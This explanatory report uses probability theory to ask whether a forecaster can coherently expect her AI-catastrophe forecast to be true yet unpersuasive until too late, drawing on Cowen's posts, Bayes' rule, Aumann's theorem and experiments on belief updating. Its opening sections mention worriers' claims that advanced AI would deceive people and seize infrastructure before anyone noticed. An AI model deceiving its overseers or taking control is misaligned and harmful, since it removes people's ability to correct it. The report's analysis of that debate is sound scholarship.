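# When it is coherent to believe that your forecast is right and will not persuade others

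## The question and the tools needed to answer it

Some forecasters believe both that a particular event is coming and that most people will not accept the forecast until accepting it no longer helps. In this report, "privileged foresight" means this pair of beliefs, and "the deadline" means the moment after which persuasion is useless. Whether a person can rationally hold both beliefs is a question for epistemology, the study of what people are entitled to believe, and for the part of economics that deals with how people learn from evidence and from one another. The question is now disputed in arguments about artificial intelligence, because some people expect AI systems to kill everyone or take control for good, and also expect most of the public, governments and investors to stay unconvinced until it is too late.

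Tyler Cowen, an economist who co-writes the blog Marginal Revolution, has raised the objection twice. His October 2024 post *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* describes an informal debate in Berkeley where worried people told him that the end would come as a complete surprise, because advanced AI would be good at deception. Cowen inferred that if markets do not fall even partly in advance, then nothing that happens along the way will persuade even a few more investors, so the worriers are predicting that their own ideas will stop spreading. He took that as a sign of a weak argument. He also asked why anyone should hold the view now if twenty more years of evidence and argument will persuade nobody else.

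Cowen returned to the subject in August 2026. Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026) advised worried people to buy put options, which pay out when prices fall, arguing that most of the bad scenarios would involve visible trouble first. Somebody on Twitter replied that by the time any humans start to worry about a takeover, AIs will already control all the infrastructure. Cowen answered, in Marginal Revolution's *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies*, that the person replying was already a human worried about a takeover. He argued that anyone who sees the problems coming, but expects nobody else to notice as they multiply in public, is claiming a "remarkable oracle-like epistemic status" for themselves and hardly anyone else. He called the position "obviously absurd, albeit not logically self-contradictory in the narrow sense."

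The concession in that last phrase matters because, if the position does not contradict itself, something else must be wrong with it. Cowen mostly leaves the reader to work out what, since he thinks the answers to his questions are obvious. Answering them properly requires breaking the position into its parts and using a little probability theory.

### Four claims

Let Anne be the forecaster and Bob the person she expects to stay unpersuaded. Let H be the forecast in dispute, a statement that is either true or false. Anne's privileged foresight then consists of four claims:

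1. H is probably true.
2. Bob, like most people, now doubts H.
3. Evidence for H will mount before the deadline.
4. Bob will still doubt H at the deadline.

Not everyone who worries about AI holds all four claims, and many reject claim 1 as it stands. The writer Tom Chivers, whom Cowen quotes in the first of the August posts, expects AI to boost the economy enormously and sees a "non-trivial tail risk" that it kills everyone. The puzzle remains when claim 1 is weakened in this way, because a large and lasting gap between Anne's confidence in H and Bob's is enough to create it.

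Claim 2 depends on who Bob is. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 25% were not. Someone who gives a catastrophe a 5% chance may well be very concerned, so this does not mean that most Americans think H probable. Figures for researchers come closer to a probability. Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues, in which over half of 1,580 AI researchers put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment at 10% or more. A researcher who says 10% thinks that AI could kill everyone but probably won't.

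Bob could still stand for many people. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepts that AI has many real risks but tells readers not to worry about extinction by 2030. Peck (2026), in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, asked an analyst at S&P whether the AI apocalypse mattered to him, and he said "No." Cowen wrote in 2024 that most intelligent North Americans interested in the subject had heard the arguments and were not persuaded. By the autumn of 2026, that claim was easier to make about investors than about the public.

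The person on Twitter denied claim 3, at least as far as public evidence goes, holding that nothing alarming enough shows up in time. Bob's continued doubt then needs no special explanation, since he has seen nothing that ought to change his mind. Anne's belief does need one, since she has seen no more than he has. Cowen also makes this point, asking how someone who expects a sudden and furtive end can know so much about it beforehand.

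The evidence for claim 4 is mixed. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 about AI causing the end of humanity. In 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%. Concern rose nineteen points among liberals and barely changed among conservatives, though both groups could follow the same news. A forecaster who said in 2023 that nobody would change their mind was therefore wrong, but one who said this only of conservatives was roughly right. Cowen's wording, in which the evidence persuades nobody else, is stronger than it needs to be. Anne can expect her view to spread without reaching most people by the deadline, but she then needs to explain why it would stop where it does.

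Someone can also be alarmed without holding claim 4. In *AI Tweets* (2026), a blogger gives AI "a very real chance of getting us all killed" but thinks it probably won't, because many people will work very hard to prevent it.

### Disbelief and inaction

Claim 4 is about what Bob will believe, which is easy to confuse with what he will do. The reason people won't believe a forecast is different from the reason they will believe it and not act.

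A government could fully accept H and still do little. In a May speech, the Australian Treasury (2026) attributed likely underinvestment in reducing extinction risk, by both markets and governments, to intergenerational externalities and global public goods. That is, many of the people who would benefit are not yet born, and a country that pays for safety shares the benefit with every country that does not.

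*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) is an example of someone believing in a plan that he can't yet fully act on. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, writes that the industry must improve its models more slowly. His plan has three steps, and Anthropic committed by itself only to the first, which gives outside evaluators employee-like access to the company. In the second, AI companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some forms of that agreement are legally difficult and need government support. The third step needs a deal with authoritarian governments. Amodei doesn't need more evidence to take the second and third steps, but he can't take them without other people.

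Similarly, an investor who believed H might own the same shares as one who did not. Peck reports the argument that a dangerous AI is, if anything, good for AI companies, because businesses and governments will have to spend money on AI to defend themselves. Peck adds that existential risk is hard to hedge.

So a forecaster who predicts that others will not act on her forecast can point to their incentives, without claiming better foresight than anyone else. Cowen's question applies only to a forecaster who predicts that others will not believe her.

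### Credences and Bayes' rule

A credence is a degree of belief in a statement, expressed as a probability. A person's credence before seeing a piece of evidence is her prior, and her credence afterwards is her posterior. How much the evidence should change her credence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the statement is true divided by its probability if the statement is false.

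Bayes' rule is the formula that connects these, and it is simplest in odds. A credence of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, since H has 20 chances in a hundred against 80 for its being false. The rule is then:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

Suppose Bob's credence in H is 20% and Anne's is 80%. Within a year, safety evaluators will report whether they found a certain warning sign. Anne and Bob agree that the sign has a 60% chance of appearing if H is true and a 20% chance if H is false, so the likelihood ratio is 3. If the sign appears, Bob's odds rise from 1:4 to 3:4, a credence of about 43%, and Anne's rise from 4:1 to 12:1, or about 92%. If it does not appear, the likelihood ratio is 40% over 80%, or one half, so Bob's credence falls to about 11% and Anne's to about 67%.

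Two people with different priors can respond to the evidence in the same way and still end up far apart. If a person's prior is low enough, even strong evidence can leave them doubtful. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, gives the example of a medical test with a likelihood ratio of 19 for a condition that one person in a hundred has. After a positive result, the probability of illness is about 16%, so the patient is still more likely to be healthy than ill. Someone who stays doubtful after seeing good evidence has therefore not necessarily made a mistake.

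### The martingale property

Before the evaluators report, Bob can work out what he expects to believe afterwards. He gives the sign a 28% chance of appearing, which is 20% × 60% for the case where H is true plus 80% × 20% for the case where it is false. He can then average his two possible posteriors, weighting each by how likely he thinks it is. Anne can do the same with her own numbers.

| | Prior | Chance of the sign | Posterior if it appears | Posterior if it does not | Expected posterior |
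| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bob | 20% | 28% | 43% | 11% | 20% |
| Anne | 80% | 52% | 92% | 67% | 80% |

Each of them expects, on average, to end up where they started. This is the martingale property: a rational agent's expected future credence equals her present credence. (A martingale, in probability theory, is a process like a gambler's winnings in a fair game, with no expected drift up or down.)

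Bob's arithmetic shows why. Multiplying his 28% probability that the sign appears by his posterior of 3/7 gives 12%, his probability that H is true and the sign appears. Multiplying the remaining 72% by 1/9 gives 8%, his probability that H is true and the sign does not appear. H can be true only in these two ways, so the two probabilities must add up to his prior of 20%. The same reasoning applies with more than two outcomes or more than one report. *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues, 2025) notes that the result is the same whether the analyst looks ahead to the next observation or to the next 100 billion.

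The property can hold even when good and bad news are not equally likely. Metodiev and colleagues work through a case with two hypotheses about repeated trials. Under the first, the chance of success is exactly one half, and under the second, it could be anything. An analyst starts at 50% on each, sees five successes in a row, and now gives the second hypothesis 84%. A sixth success has an 80% chance and would raise that to about 90%. A failure has a 20% chance and would cut it to about 60%. A small rise is therefore likely, but the less likely fall is large enough to offset it exactly on average.

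This limits what Anne can mean by claim 3. She can coherently think it very likely that next year's news will favour H, but she cannot coherently expect to be more confident on average than she is today. If she is certain that in ten years the case will have brought her to 99%, she should be at 99% already. As Liang puts the intuition, someone who expects more information to change her mind should ask why she has not changed it yet.

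*Martingale Score* (2025) turns the property into a test of language models. If an observer can predict from a model's starting belief which way it will revise that belief, then the starting belief is influencing the revision in a way that only evidence should. The paper uses the size of this effect to measure what it calls belief entrenchment. The test also works on people. If Anne becomes a little surer of H every year whatever the news is, she is not learning from it.

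Cowen's question sounds much like Liang's, but it is not an application of the martingale property. Under that property, Anne's credence today equals the average of her possible credences tomorrow, weighted by her own probabilities. By itself, the property doesn't determine where she should expect Bob's credence to end up.

### What "coherent" can mean

Whether privileged foresight is coherent depends on which of three standards the word stands for.

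The weakest form of coherence is consistency with the axioms of probability. The usual argument for it is the Dutch book, a set of bets that a person considers individually fair but that together guarantee her a loss. Suppose Anne gives a hypothesis H a credence of 80% and its negation 30%. She will pay 80 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if H is true and 30 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if H is false, spending $1.10 to collect $1. *Generalizing Information to the Evolution of Rational Belief* (2019) notes that Bayesian epistemology defines rational belief as belief that is not vulnerable to a Dutch book.

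Privileged foresight easily satisfies the probability axioms. Suppose Anne gives H 80%, and gives 90% to the statement that Bob will still doubt H at the deadline. Her credences are coherent as long as her credence in both together is between 70% and 80%. The axioms constrain how her credences relate to one another and include no assumptions about how Bob thinks. This is presumably the narrow sense in which Cowen finds no contradiction, and it is a weak test, since almost any strange belief can pass it.

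A stricter standard is consistency with what Anne believes about other people's reasoning. Suppose she expects three warning signs like the one above, each independent of the others given the truth about H. She expects Bob to see all three before the deadline, read them as she does and follow Bayes' rule. The three signs would multiply his odds by 27, from 1:4 to 27:4, raising his credence from 20% to 87%. If she also expects him to go on doubting H, her beliefs about Bob conflict, and she has to give one up. She could consistently expect him to go on doubting H if she actually believed that he starts much lower than she had assumed, since the same three signs would raise a credence of 1% to only 21%. The same is true if she believed that he will not see what she sees, will read it differently or will distrust whoever reports it, or that the signs will come too late.

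Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem, which Liang proves, shows how strict this standard can become. Suppose two people have a common prior, meaning they would hold the same credences if they had the same information. Suppose also that their current credences in H are common knowledge, meaning each knows the other's, knows that the other knows, and so on without end. Then their credences must be equal. If Anne accepts both assumptions about herself and Bob, she cannot also say that they disagree. Both assumptions are strong, and she may well have grounds to reject one. Cowen's complaint about oracle-like status belongs at this level, because he accuses her of having one account of learning for herself and another for everybody else.

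The most demanding standard is justification by evidence. Anne might believe H because of a dream, and believe that Bob will never agree because people are stubborn. Her credences could obey the probability axioms and her beliefs about Bob could be consistent, and she would still have no good reason to believe either claim. To meet this standard, she needs evidence for H and separate evidence for whatever she thinks will keep Bob from accepting it. When Cowen asks the worried "What is it that you know," he is asking for such evidence.

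It is also the hardest standard to apply. Gilman (2026), in *The Epistemic Crisis Behind the AI Crazy*, argues that there is no broadly shared way to establish what entitles anyone to regard a claim about the future as true, and that the wildly divergent forecasts about AI show this most plainly. If he is right, Anne and Bob could agree on every fact to date and still disagree about whether her grounds are good, which would explain why their argument is so hard to settle. But this would not make all grounds equally good, and Anne would still have to explain why the evidence convinced her and will not convince him.

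## Why a forecaster should normally expect evidence to bring others closer

By the martingale property, Anne should expect no change, on average, in her own credence in H, but she can expect a change in Bob's. In the simplest case, Anne and Bob have different priors, will see the same evidence, and agree on how probable that evidence is if H is true and if H is false. If Anne is more confident in H than Bob is, she should expect the evidence to raise his credence.

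Anne thinks H is probably true, and evidence tends to favour whatever is true, so she thinks the evidence will probably favour H. Bob will update on it by Bayes' rule, so she expects his probability for H to rise. Bob thinks H is probably false, and by the same reasoning he expects the evidence to lower Anne's.

### The theorem and its conditions

Kartik, Lee and Suen turned this reasoning into a theorem in *Information Validates the Prior* (2021). An experiment here means any source of evidence, and one experiment is more informative than another if adding noise to the first would reproduce the second. Under the theorem, Anne expects a more informative experiment to bring Bob's estimate closer, on average, to her prior.

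An uninformative experiment leaves Bob's credence unchanged. An experiment that settles the question takes it to 100% if H is true and to 0% if H is false. If Anne is at 80%, she gives the first result an 80% chance, so she expects Bob's credence to average 80%, which is her own prior. For experiments between these extremes, Kartik and colleagues prove that Anne expects Bob to move towards her but not past her, and that she expects a bigger move from a more informative experiment.

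The theorem has two conditions. Suppose the question is how much harm a new technology will do, on a scale from none to catastrophe. The first condition is that, for any two levels of harm, Anne's odds on the worse one against the milder one are at least as high as Bob's. The second is that we can rank the experiment's possible results so that a higher result always favours worse outcomes over milder ones.

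If H can only be true or false, both conditions hold automatically. There is only one pair of outcomes to compare, so unless two people agree, one of them must give H a higher probability. Each result also has a single likelihood ratio, which is enough to rank it.

The theorem can fail when there are three outcomes. Kartik and colleagues give an example in their paper's online appendix, adapted here so that Anne is the pessimist. No harm scores 0, moderate harm 1 and catastrophe 2. Anne is certain of catastrophe. Bob gives 40% to no harm and 60% to moderate harm, so he expects a score of 0.6. A study will show only whether the harm will be moderate. Anne is sure it will rule out moderate harm, which would leave Bob certain of no harm and lower his expected score to 0. She therefore expects sound evidence, which both of them read correctly, to move Bob further from her. The example still works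 if each of them gives a little probability to the outcomes they had excluded.

Even when a forecast H is either true or false, "H is false" can cover several different futures. If Anne and Bob weigh those futures differently, they may disagree about how probable a piece of evidence is if H is false. The theorem can then fail, although it always holds when they agree on the likelihoods.

### The formula for two states

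Let a be Anne's prior and b be Bob's. Let the evidence be a signal that is right with probability r, so that it comes out "yes" with probability r if H is true and "no" with probability r if H is false. Anne's expectation of Bob's posterior is then:

(chance of "yes" by Anne's prior × Bob's posterior after "yes") + (chance of "no" by Anne's prior × Bob's posterior after "no")

This calculation uses her prior for the chances and his for the posteriors. The calculation behind the martingale property is the same, except that it uses one person's prior for both.

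Suppose Anne is at 80%, Bob is at 10% and the signal is right 70% of the time. Anne gives "yes" a chance of 80% × 70% + 20% × 30%, which is 62%. A "yes" would move Bob to about 20.6% and a "no" would move him to about 4.5%. Weighting these by 62% and 38%, Anne expects Bob to end up at 14.5% on average. If the signal were right 90% of the time, she would expect about 37%.

| Signal is right | Anne expects Bob (now 10%) to reach | Bob expects Anne (now 80%) to reach |
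| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% of the time | 10% | 80% |
| 70% | 14.5% | 72% |
| 90% | 37% | 43% |
| 99% | 73% | 14% |
| Always | 80% | 10% |

The expectations in the last two columns are both rational, but they can't both be good predictions. Liang makes the same point about the general theorem, where each person's expectation is subjective and only one of the two can be correct.

A little algebra shows why the movement is always towards Anne. Let T be Bob's average posterior if H is true, and F his average posterior if H is false. Anne's expectation is aT + (1 − a)F. Bob's own expectation is bT + (1 − b)F, which by the martingale property equals b. Subtracting one from the other gives:

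expected change in Bob's credence = (a − b) × (T − F)

So Anne expects Bob to close a fraction T − F of the gap between them. This fraction depends on Bob's prior and the signal's quality, but not on Anne's prior. With the 70% signal, T is 15.8% and F is 9.4%, so she expects him to close about 6% of a 70-point gap. With the 90% signal, she expects him to close 39% of it.

The last step is to show that T is larger than F. Francetich and Kreps (2014) proved in *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average* that if a statement is true, a Bayesian's expected posterior in it is at least as high as her prior, and strictly higher unless the evidence is uninformative. So T is above b, and applying the same result to the negation of H shows that F is below b. Kartik and colleagues note that the two theorems are equivalent when there are only two states, though neither implies the other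 in general.

Evidence moves people toward the truth only on average. Francetich and Kreps describe Alice, who gives a 10% chance to a die being loaded so that it lands on five one time in five instead of one time in six. If the die is loaded, there is still an 80% chance that a throw shows some other number, so the most likely result is that Alice becomes slightly more wrong, with her credence in the truth falling to 9.6%. A five would raise it to 11.8%. Her expected posterior is 10.06%, barely above the 10% she started with.

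A shared piece of evidence can also widen a disagreement. Suppose Anne is at 20% and Bob is at 1%, and a signal that is right 90% of the time comes out "yes". Anne rises to 69% and Bob to only 8%, so the gap grows from 19 points to 61, though neither has made a mistake. Before seeing the signal, Anne expected the gap to shrink slightly, to about 18 points. In log odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, the distance between two people who read the evidence alike never changes, because each adds the same number. The gap in probability shrinks on average because enough evidence takes both people towards 0% or both towards 100%, where a given distance in log odds is a small difference in probability. So if the public falls further behind a forecaster after a piece of striking news, that alone doesn't show that the public ignores evidence.

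### How fast Bob should move

Anne expects Bob's credence to rise on average, but the expected rise can be very small. When a forecast has a deadline, the speed of that change matters as much as its direction.

Speed is easiest to work out in log odds, which are zero at 50% and negative below it. Each "yes" from a 70% signal multiplies Bob's odds by 7/3, which adds 0.85 to his log odds, and each "no" subtracts 0.85. If H is true, 70% of the signals will be "yes" and 30% will be "no", so the average gain per signal is 0.7 × 0.85 − 0.3 × 0.85, or about 0.34. This average is always positive for informative evidence about a true statement. According to Francetich and Kreps, the statistician I. J. Good published this result in 1965 and credited it to Alan Turing.

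Bob starts at 10%, which is log odds of −2.2. Each signal raises his log odds by 0.34 on average, so his average log odds reach zero after about 6.5 signals. He would need about 14 signals if he started at 1%, and about 41 if he started at one in a million.

| Signal is right | Signals needed from 10% | From 1% | From one in a million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% of the time | 27 | 57 | 170 |
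| 70% | 6.5 | 14 | 41 |
| 90% | 1.3 | 2.6 | 7.9 |

Someone who thinks H is absurd can be persuaded with less evidence than their low probability might suggest. A person who gives H a one-in-a-million chance needs only about three times as much evidence to reach 50% as a person who starts at 1%, even though their starting probability is ten thousand times smaller. Evidence multiplies odds, so even very low odds can rise quickly if evidence for H keeps coming.

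The quality of the evidence matters more. A signal that is right 90% of the time is worth about five that are right 70% of the time, or more than twenty that are right 60% of the time. Throws of Alice's die are even weaker evidence. If the die really is loaded, each throw adds 0.0038 to the log odds on average, so she would need almost 580 throws to get from 10% to even odds.

These counts include only independent signals. Twenty newspaper articles about one safety evaluation count as one signal, and a forecaster who treats them as twenty will expect Bob to move much faster than he should.

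Suppose H is true, the deadline is three years away and one independent 70% signal arrives every quarter. Twelve signals add about 4.1 to a person's log odds on average. That would take someone who starts at 10% to about 87%, and someone who starts at 1% to about 37%. Someone who starts at one in a million would still be below one in ten thousand. So Anne can coherently expect the people who start at 1% and one in a million to doubt H at the deadline, even though they read every signal correctly, but she can't coherently expect this of the person who starts at 10%.

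Averages hide the effect of luck in which signals Bob sees. If H is true and Bob starts at 10%, he has about a 65% chance of thinking H more likely than not after seven signals, 87% after 15 and 96% after 25. Anne's complete forecast is that H is true and Bob will still doubt it. If she is at 80% on H and expects Bob to see 15 signals, she can give that combination only about a 10% chance, since H must be true (80%) and the signals must fail to persuade him (13% if H is true). The probability axioms alone would let her give it 70% or more, and the lower figure comes from her beliefs about how Bob learns.

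The evidence could mislead Bob, but it is unlikely to mislead him by much for long. Francetich and Kreps show that if H is true, the chance of finding Bob's credence below some low level is at most the logarithm of his prior divided by the logarithm of that level. For a fall from 10% to 0.1%, this bound is one third. The two-state case has a tighter bound. If H is true, the odds against H follow a martingale, so the chance that they ever grow from 9:1 to 999:1 is at most 9/999, or just under 1%.

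The same arithmetic limits how much evidence Anne can predict. If Bob starts at 10% and is still below 50% at the deadline, the evidence he has seen must have multiplied his odds by less than 9. If he starts at 1%, it must have multiplied them by less than 99. Anne can assume that Bob starts with a low probability, that he will see little evidence, or some of both, but she can't say that he will stay doubtful however much evidence arrives.

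Cowen's version of the worriers' forecast, in which nobody else is persuaded, is harder still to defend, because Bob stands for many people with different priors. A single "yes" from a 70% signal moves everyone who was between 30% and 50% above 50%. Favourable evidence could convert nobody only if nobody was in that range. A forecaster who thinks the evidence will be favourable and that people will read it as she does should expect others to convert gradually, starting with those who were already close to 50%.

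In this simplest case, where Bob sees what Anne sees and interprets it as she does, she therefore cannot coherently expect him not to move at all. She could expect him to move too slowly, but only if she believes that he starts far away or that the evidence before the deadline will be weak. If that evidence will be too weak to move Bob from 10% to 50%, though, she needs another explanation for her own 80%, either evidence that he lacks or a different starting point that she can defend.

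### What happens in the long run

Bob's slowness wouldn't matter if there were no deadline. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that two people who watch the same stream of data forever will come to agree about the future, however different their priors, so long as neither gives zero probability to anything the other thinks possible. The QuantEcon lecture *Merging of Opinions* contrasts this result with Aumann's, in which the two people share a prior but have different information.

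Anne at 80% and Bob at 10% satisfy the condition, given that they agree about the likelihoods. They would not if Bob were at exactly 0%, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. In an example from QuantEcon, two people watch a coin being flipped. One is certain that it lands heads 30% of the time, and the other is certain that the figure is 75%. Because both are certain, no number of flips brings them together.

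The theorem gives no timescale for agreement, and the simulations in the lecture show that it can take a while. A sceptic begins by expecting about 11% heads and an optimist by expecting about 89%, but both give some probability to every possible bias. They watch a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. After 600 flips, their forecasts for the next flip are about one percentage point apart. Their forecasts for the whole future are further apart, although the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any future event has fallen from 0.99 to 0.23.

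In another set of 80 simulations, QuantEcon drew the coin's true bias from the sceptic's own prior. This largest difference still averaged 0.49 after 500 flips and 0.30 after 2,000. It shrank most slowly for coins that hardly ever landed heads, which the optimist had initially thought almost impossible. Expected disagreement can also rise before it falls. In a small example with five possible outcomes, the first observation raises it from 0.20 to 0.23, and the second removes it completely.

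Blackwell and Dubins's theorem implies that a forecaster who disagrees with most others can't expect the disagreement to last forever. But her forecast is about a particular date, and a theorem about the limit is compatible with any amount of disagreement in 2030.

### What people expect of one another

All of this describes ideal reasoners. Agranov and Detkova (2026), in *How People Think Others Update Beliefs*, tested whether real people expect evidence to bring others closer. They recruited 603 Americans online and showed them true and false factual statements, such as that rhino horn is made of the same protein as hair and nails, or that the United States spent more than 10% of its 2023 federal budget on foreign aid. Participants first said how likely they thought a statement was to be true. They then worked with signals that were right either 65% or 90% of the time, and knew which accuracy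 applied.

About 200 people took part in each of three treatments. In the first, people only updated their own beliefs. In the second, they saw another person's prior and signal, and predicted that person's posterior. In the third, which is closest to Anne's position, they saw a group's prior and the accuracy of the signals, but not the signals themselves, and predicted the group's average posterior. Each participant had a one in five chance of entering a draw in which an accurate answer could earn them $10.

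When participants had roughly the same prior as the group, they expected the group's average belief to stay about the same, as the martingale property requires. They predicted a shift that was indistinguishable from zero for the 65% signal and about 5 points for the 90% signal. When their prior differed from the group's, they expected the group to move towards them. The 65% signal closed the expected gap by 12 points on average, and the 90% signal closed it by another 5.

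The participants were right about the direction of the shift but wrong about its size. Under Bayes' rule, a 65% signal should close at most 9% of the gap between Anne and Bob, whatever Bob's prior is, which is less than 4 points of a 40-point gap. A 90% signal should close between 16 and 26 points of the same gap if Bob's prior is between 10% and 90%. The participants expected far too large a shift from weak evidence, and hardly any more from strong evidence. The signal's accuracy clearly affected their expectations only when the two priors were more than about 34 points apart. On three politically charged statements, accuracy had no effect, and they expected a shift of about 10 points from either signal.

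Agranov and Detkova trace most of this to how participants thought other people would respond to a given signal. They fitted a model in which a person can give too much or too little weight to their prior and to the evidence, and Bayes' rule gives each a weight of 1. In their own updates, participants gave a weight of 0.55 to the prior and 0.46 to the evidence. They expected others to give 0.31 to the prior and 0.43 to the evidence. Participants therefore thought others responded to evidence much as they did but gave less weight to the prior, which pulls beliefs even further towards 50%.

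These weights describe people who respond readily to evidence. In the fitted model, someone at 10% who receives a favourable 70% signal moves to about 31%, whereas Bayes' rule would take them to 21%. Even participants who had reported 0% or 100% and then received a contrary signal lowered their confidence in their original answer, to a median of 80% and a mean of 63%. A strict Bayesian who was certain would not have moved. If this is typical, few people really violate Blackwell and Dubins's condition, even if some report complete certainty. But the evidence comes from single signals about trivia, and people may well defend their opinions about the end of the world more firmly.

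On the political statements, participants expected other people to be much more entrenched than those people actually were. They predicted a weight of 0.74 on the prior and 0.30 on the evidence, but the actual weights were about 0.52 and 0.39. This finding is tentative because it rests on only three statements, but it implies that if Anne thinks of H as a political subject, she is likely to underestimate how far a piece of evidence will move Bob.

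Outside the laboratory, people usually expect others to come to share their views. In *The Belief in a Favorable Future*, Rogers, Moore and Norton (2017) asked 254 Americans for their own views on nine topics and how they thought opinion would change. On every topic, most people expected others to move toward their view, from 64% on basketball to 91% on Donald Trump. In a second study, with 602 people and money at stake, 83% of Trump's supporters thought that support for him would grow over the next year, compared with 23% of his detractors.

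Rogers and colleagues explain this partly by naive realism, the tendency to think that one sees the world objectively and that those who disagree are uninformed, irrational or biased. For matters of fact, the theorem of Kartik and colleagues would also lead one to expect some of it. Two Bayesians who disagree about whether humans are warming the climate should each expect future evidence to bring the other closer. But 75% of people also expected their favourite of Coke and Pepsi to gain, and rational updating can't explain that, because there is no fact about which is better for evidence to reveal.

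A further experiment fits both explanations. Rogers and colleagues asked one group to write down why a sensible person might share their choice of phone software, and another why a sensible person might choose the opposite. The first group came to see the choice as more objective, and more of them expected their preference to be the more popular one in five years (85%, against 70% of the second group).

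Anne is therefore unusual in being confident about a matter of fact while expecting to stay in the minority. The common bias is to expect others to come to agree with you, so a critic can't explain her pessimism about Bob as wishful thinking. But a critic could attribute it to the error that Agranov and Detkova measured, which is thinking other people's political opinions are more fixed than they are.

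## Private information and why it usually leaks out

If Bob reads evidence the way Anne does and still doubts H, she may have evidence that he lacks. This is a common and often good reason to disagree. An engineer who has watched a system fail in testing can reasonably be surer that it will fail in use than someone who has only read about it. But privileged foresight requires the disagreement to last until the deadline, and private information is hard to keep private. Bob can learn from Anne's evidence just by hearing her credence.

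Suppose Anne and Bob both start at 50% on H. Anne, who works at an AI company, has seen the results of two internal tests, and Bob has seen the result of one test run elsewhere. Each test is right 70% of the time, and the tests are independent given the truth about H. Both of Anne's tests favoured H, which takes her to 84%. Bob's test went against H, which takes him to 30%. Each knows how many tests the other has seen, but not the results.

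Anne now tells Bob only that she is at 84%. If her two tests had pointed in opposite directions she would be at 50%, and if both had gone against H she would be at 16%, so Bob can tell that both favoured it. He combines them with his own result and rises to 70%. When he tells Anne his new credence, she can tell that his test went against H, since otherwise he would have reached 93%. She comes down to 70% as well, so they now agree although neither has described their tests.

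### Aumann's theorem

Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that people with a common prior can't disagree once their credences are common knowledge, however different their evidence. Anne and Bob's agreement is an instance of this theorem. They must also both follow Bayes' rule, and each must know that the other does and what the other might have learned, as Bob knows that Anne has seen two tests. Aumann thinks that credences become common knowledge if two people tell each other theirs and trust each other.

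The proof starts with a list of every possible state of the world. Anne's evidence sorts the states into groups, and she knows only which group contains the true state. Bob's evidence sorts the same states into different groups. Whatever is common knowledge between them corresponds to a set of states, S, made up of whole groups of Anne's and also of whole groups of Bob's. If Anne's credence in H is common knowledge, it must be the same in each of her groups inside S, so it must equal the probability of H in S as a whole. The same is true of Bob's credence. Since they share a prior, H has only one probability in S, so their credences are equal.

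It isn't enough for each of them to know what the other thinks. Aumann gives an example with four equally likely states:

| State | H | Anne can narrow it down to | Bob can narrow it down to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | True | 1 or 2 | 1, 2 or 3 |
| 2 | False | 1 or 2 | 1, 2 or 3 |
| 3 | False | 3 or 4 | 1, 2 or 3 |
| 4 | True | 3 or 4 | 4 |

If the true state is 1, Anne's credence is 50% and Bob's is 33%. Anne knows Bob's credence, because it is 33% in both states she considers possible. Bob knows Anne's, because it is 50% in every state. They still disagree, though neither has made a mistake. Anne knows Bob's credence, but it is not common knowledge, because Bob thinks the state might be 3, and in state 3 Anne would not know whether he was at 33% or 100%.

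Real people may never have strict common knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* describes less demanding substitutes, and Hanson's *Disagreement is unpredictable* (2002) notes that similar agreement results hold for common belief.

Collins raises a deeper objection in *How We Can Agree to Disagree*. Aumann's theorem is about what people know, and nobody can know something false, but rational people can be certain of falsehoods. Suppose there are three equally likely states. Anne cannot tell them apart, and Bob is certain that the third is not the true one, even when it is. Anne then gives the third state a probability of one third and Bob gives it zero, yet they can have started from the same prior and be fully aware of each other's views. Collins concludes that the theorem is correct but vacuous. His example is of limited use to Anne, though, because by belief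 he means complete certainty. She would have to think that Bob had ruled something out altogether, and few people seem to be that certain of anything.

### Reaching agreement by exchanging credences

In *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982), Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed how two people can reach the common knowledge that Aumann assumed. The two people take turns announcing their credences, and each revises after hearing the other. If they have a common prior and each could have made only finitely many different observations, they will end up agreeing.

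In Aumann's example with four states, the conversation goes like this:

1. Anne says 50%. Bob learns nothing, since she would say this in any state.
2. Bob says 33%. This rules out state 4, in which he would have said 100%. Anne already knew that the state was not 4.
3. Anne says 50% again. In state 3 she would have been choosing between 3 and 4, and Bob's answer would have told her that it was 3. She would then have said 0%. So Bob can now rule out state 3.
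4. Bob is left with states 1 and 2, and says 50%.

Bob changed his number because Anne never changed hers. Aaronson (2015) explains in *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem* that the process has to end because every informative announcement splits one of the listener's groups of states into smaller ones, and a finite list of states can be split only a limited number of times.

To an onlooker, the first three lines of that conversation look like two stubborn people repeating themselves. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) recalls that two rational people can state the same conflicting credences for any number of rounds and then suddenly agree. It also proves that any finite series of credences could be the start of a rational conversation, provided that nobody contradicts a speaker who has just said 0% or 100%. So years of recorded disagreement between Anne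 and Bob wouldn't show that either was irrational.

Such examples are rare, however. In their 1982 paper, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis also proved that, outside a set of special cases with probability zero, one step is enough to bring two people to the credence they would have reached by pooling their evidence. This is because different evidence usually leads to different credences, so the listener can infer the evidence from the credence. *Review: "We can't disagree forever"*, an online discussion of the paper, describes a special case. Two people each roll a fair die in secret and consider whether the numbers match. Both say one in six whatever they rolled, so they agree at once and learn nothing. If the dice are even slightly uneven, and both people know how, each number leads to a different credence and the announcement reveals the roll.

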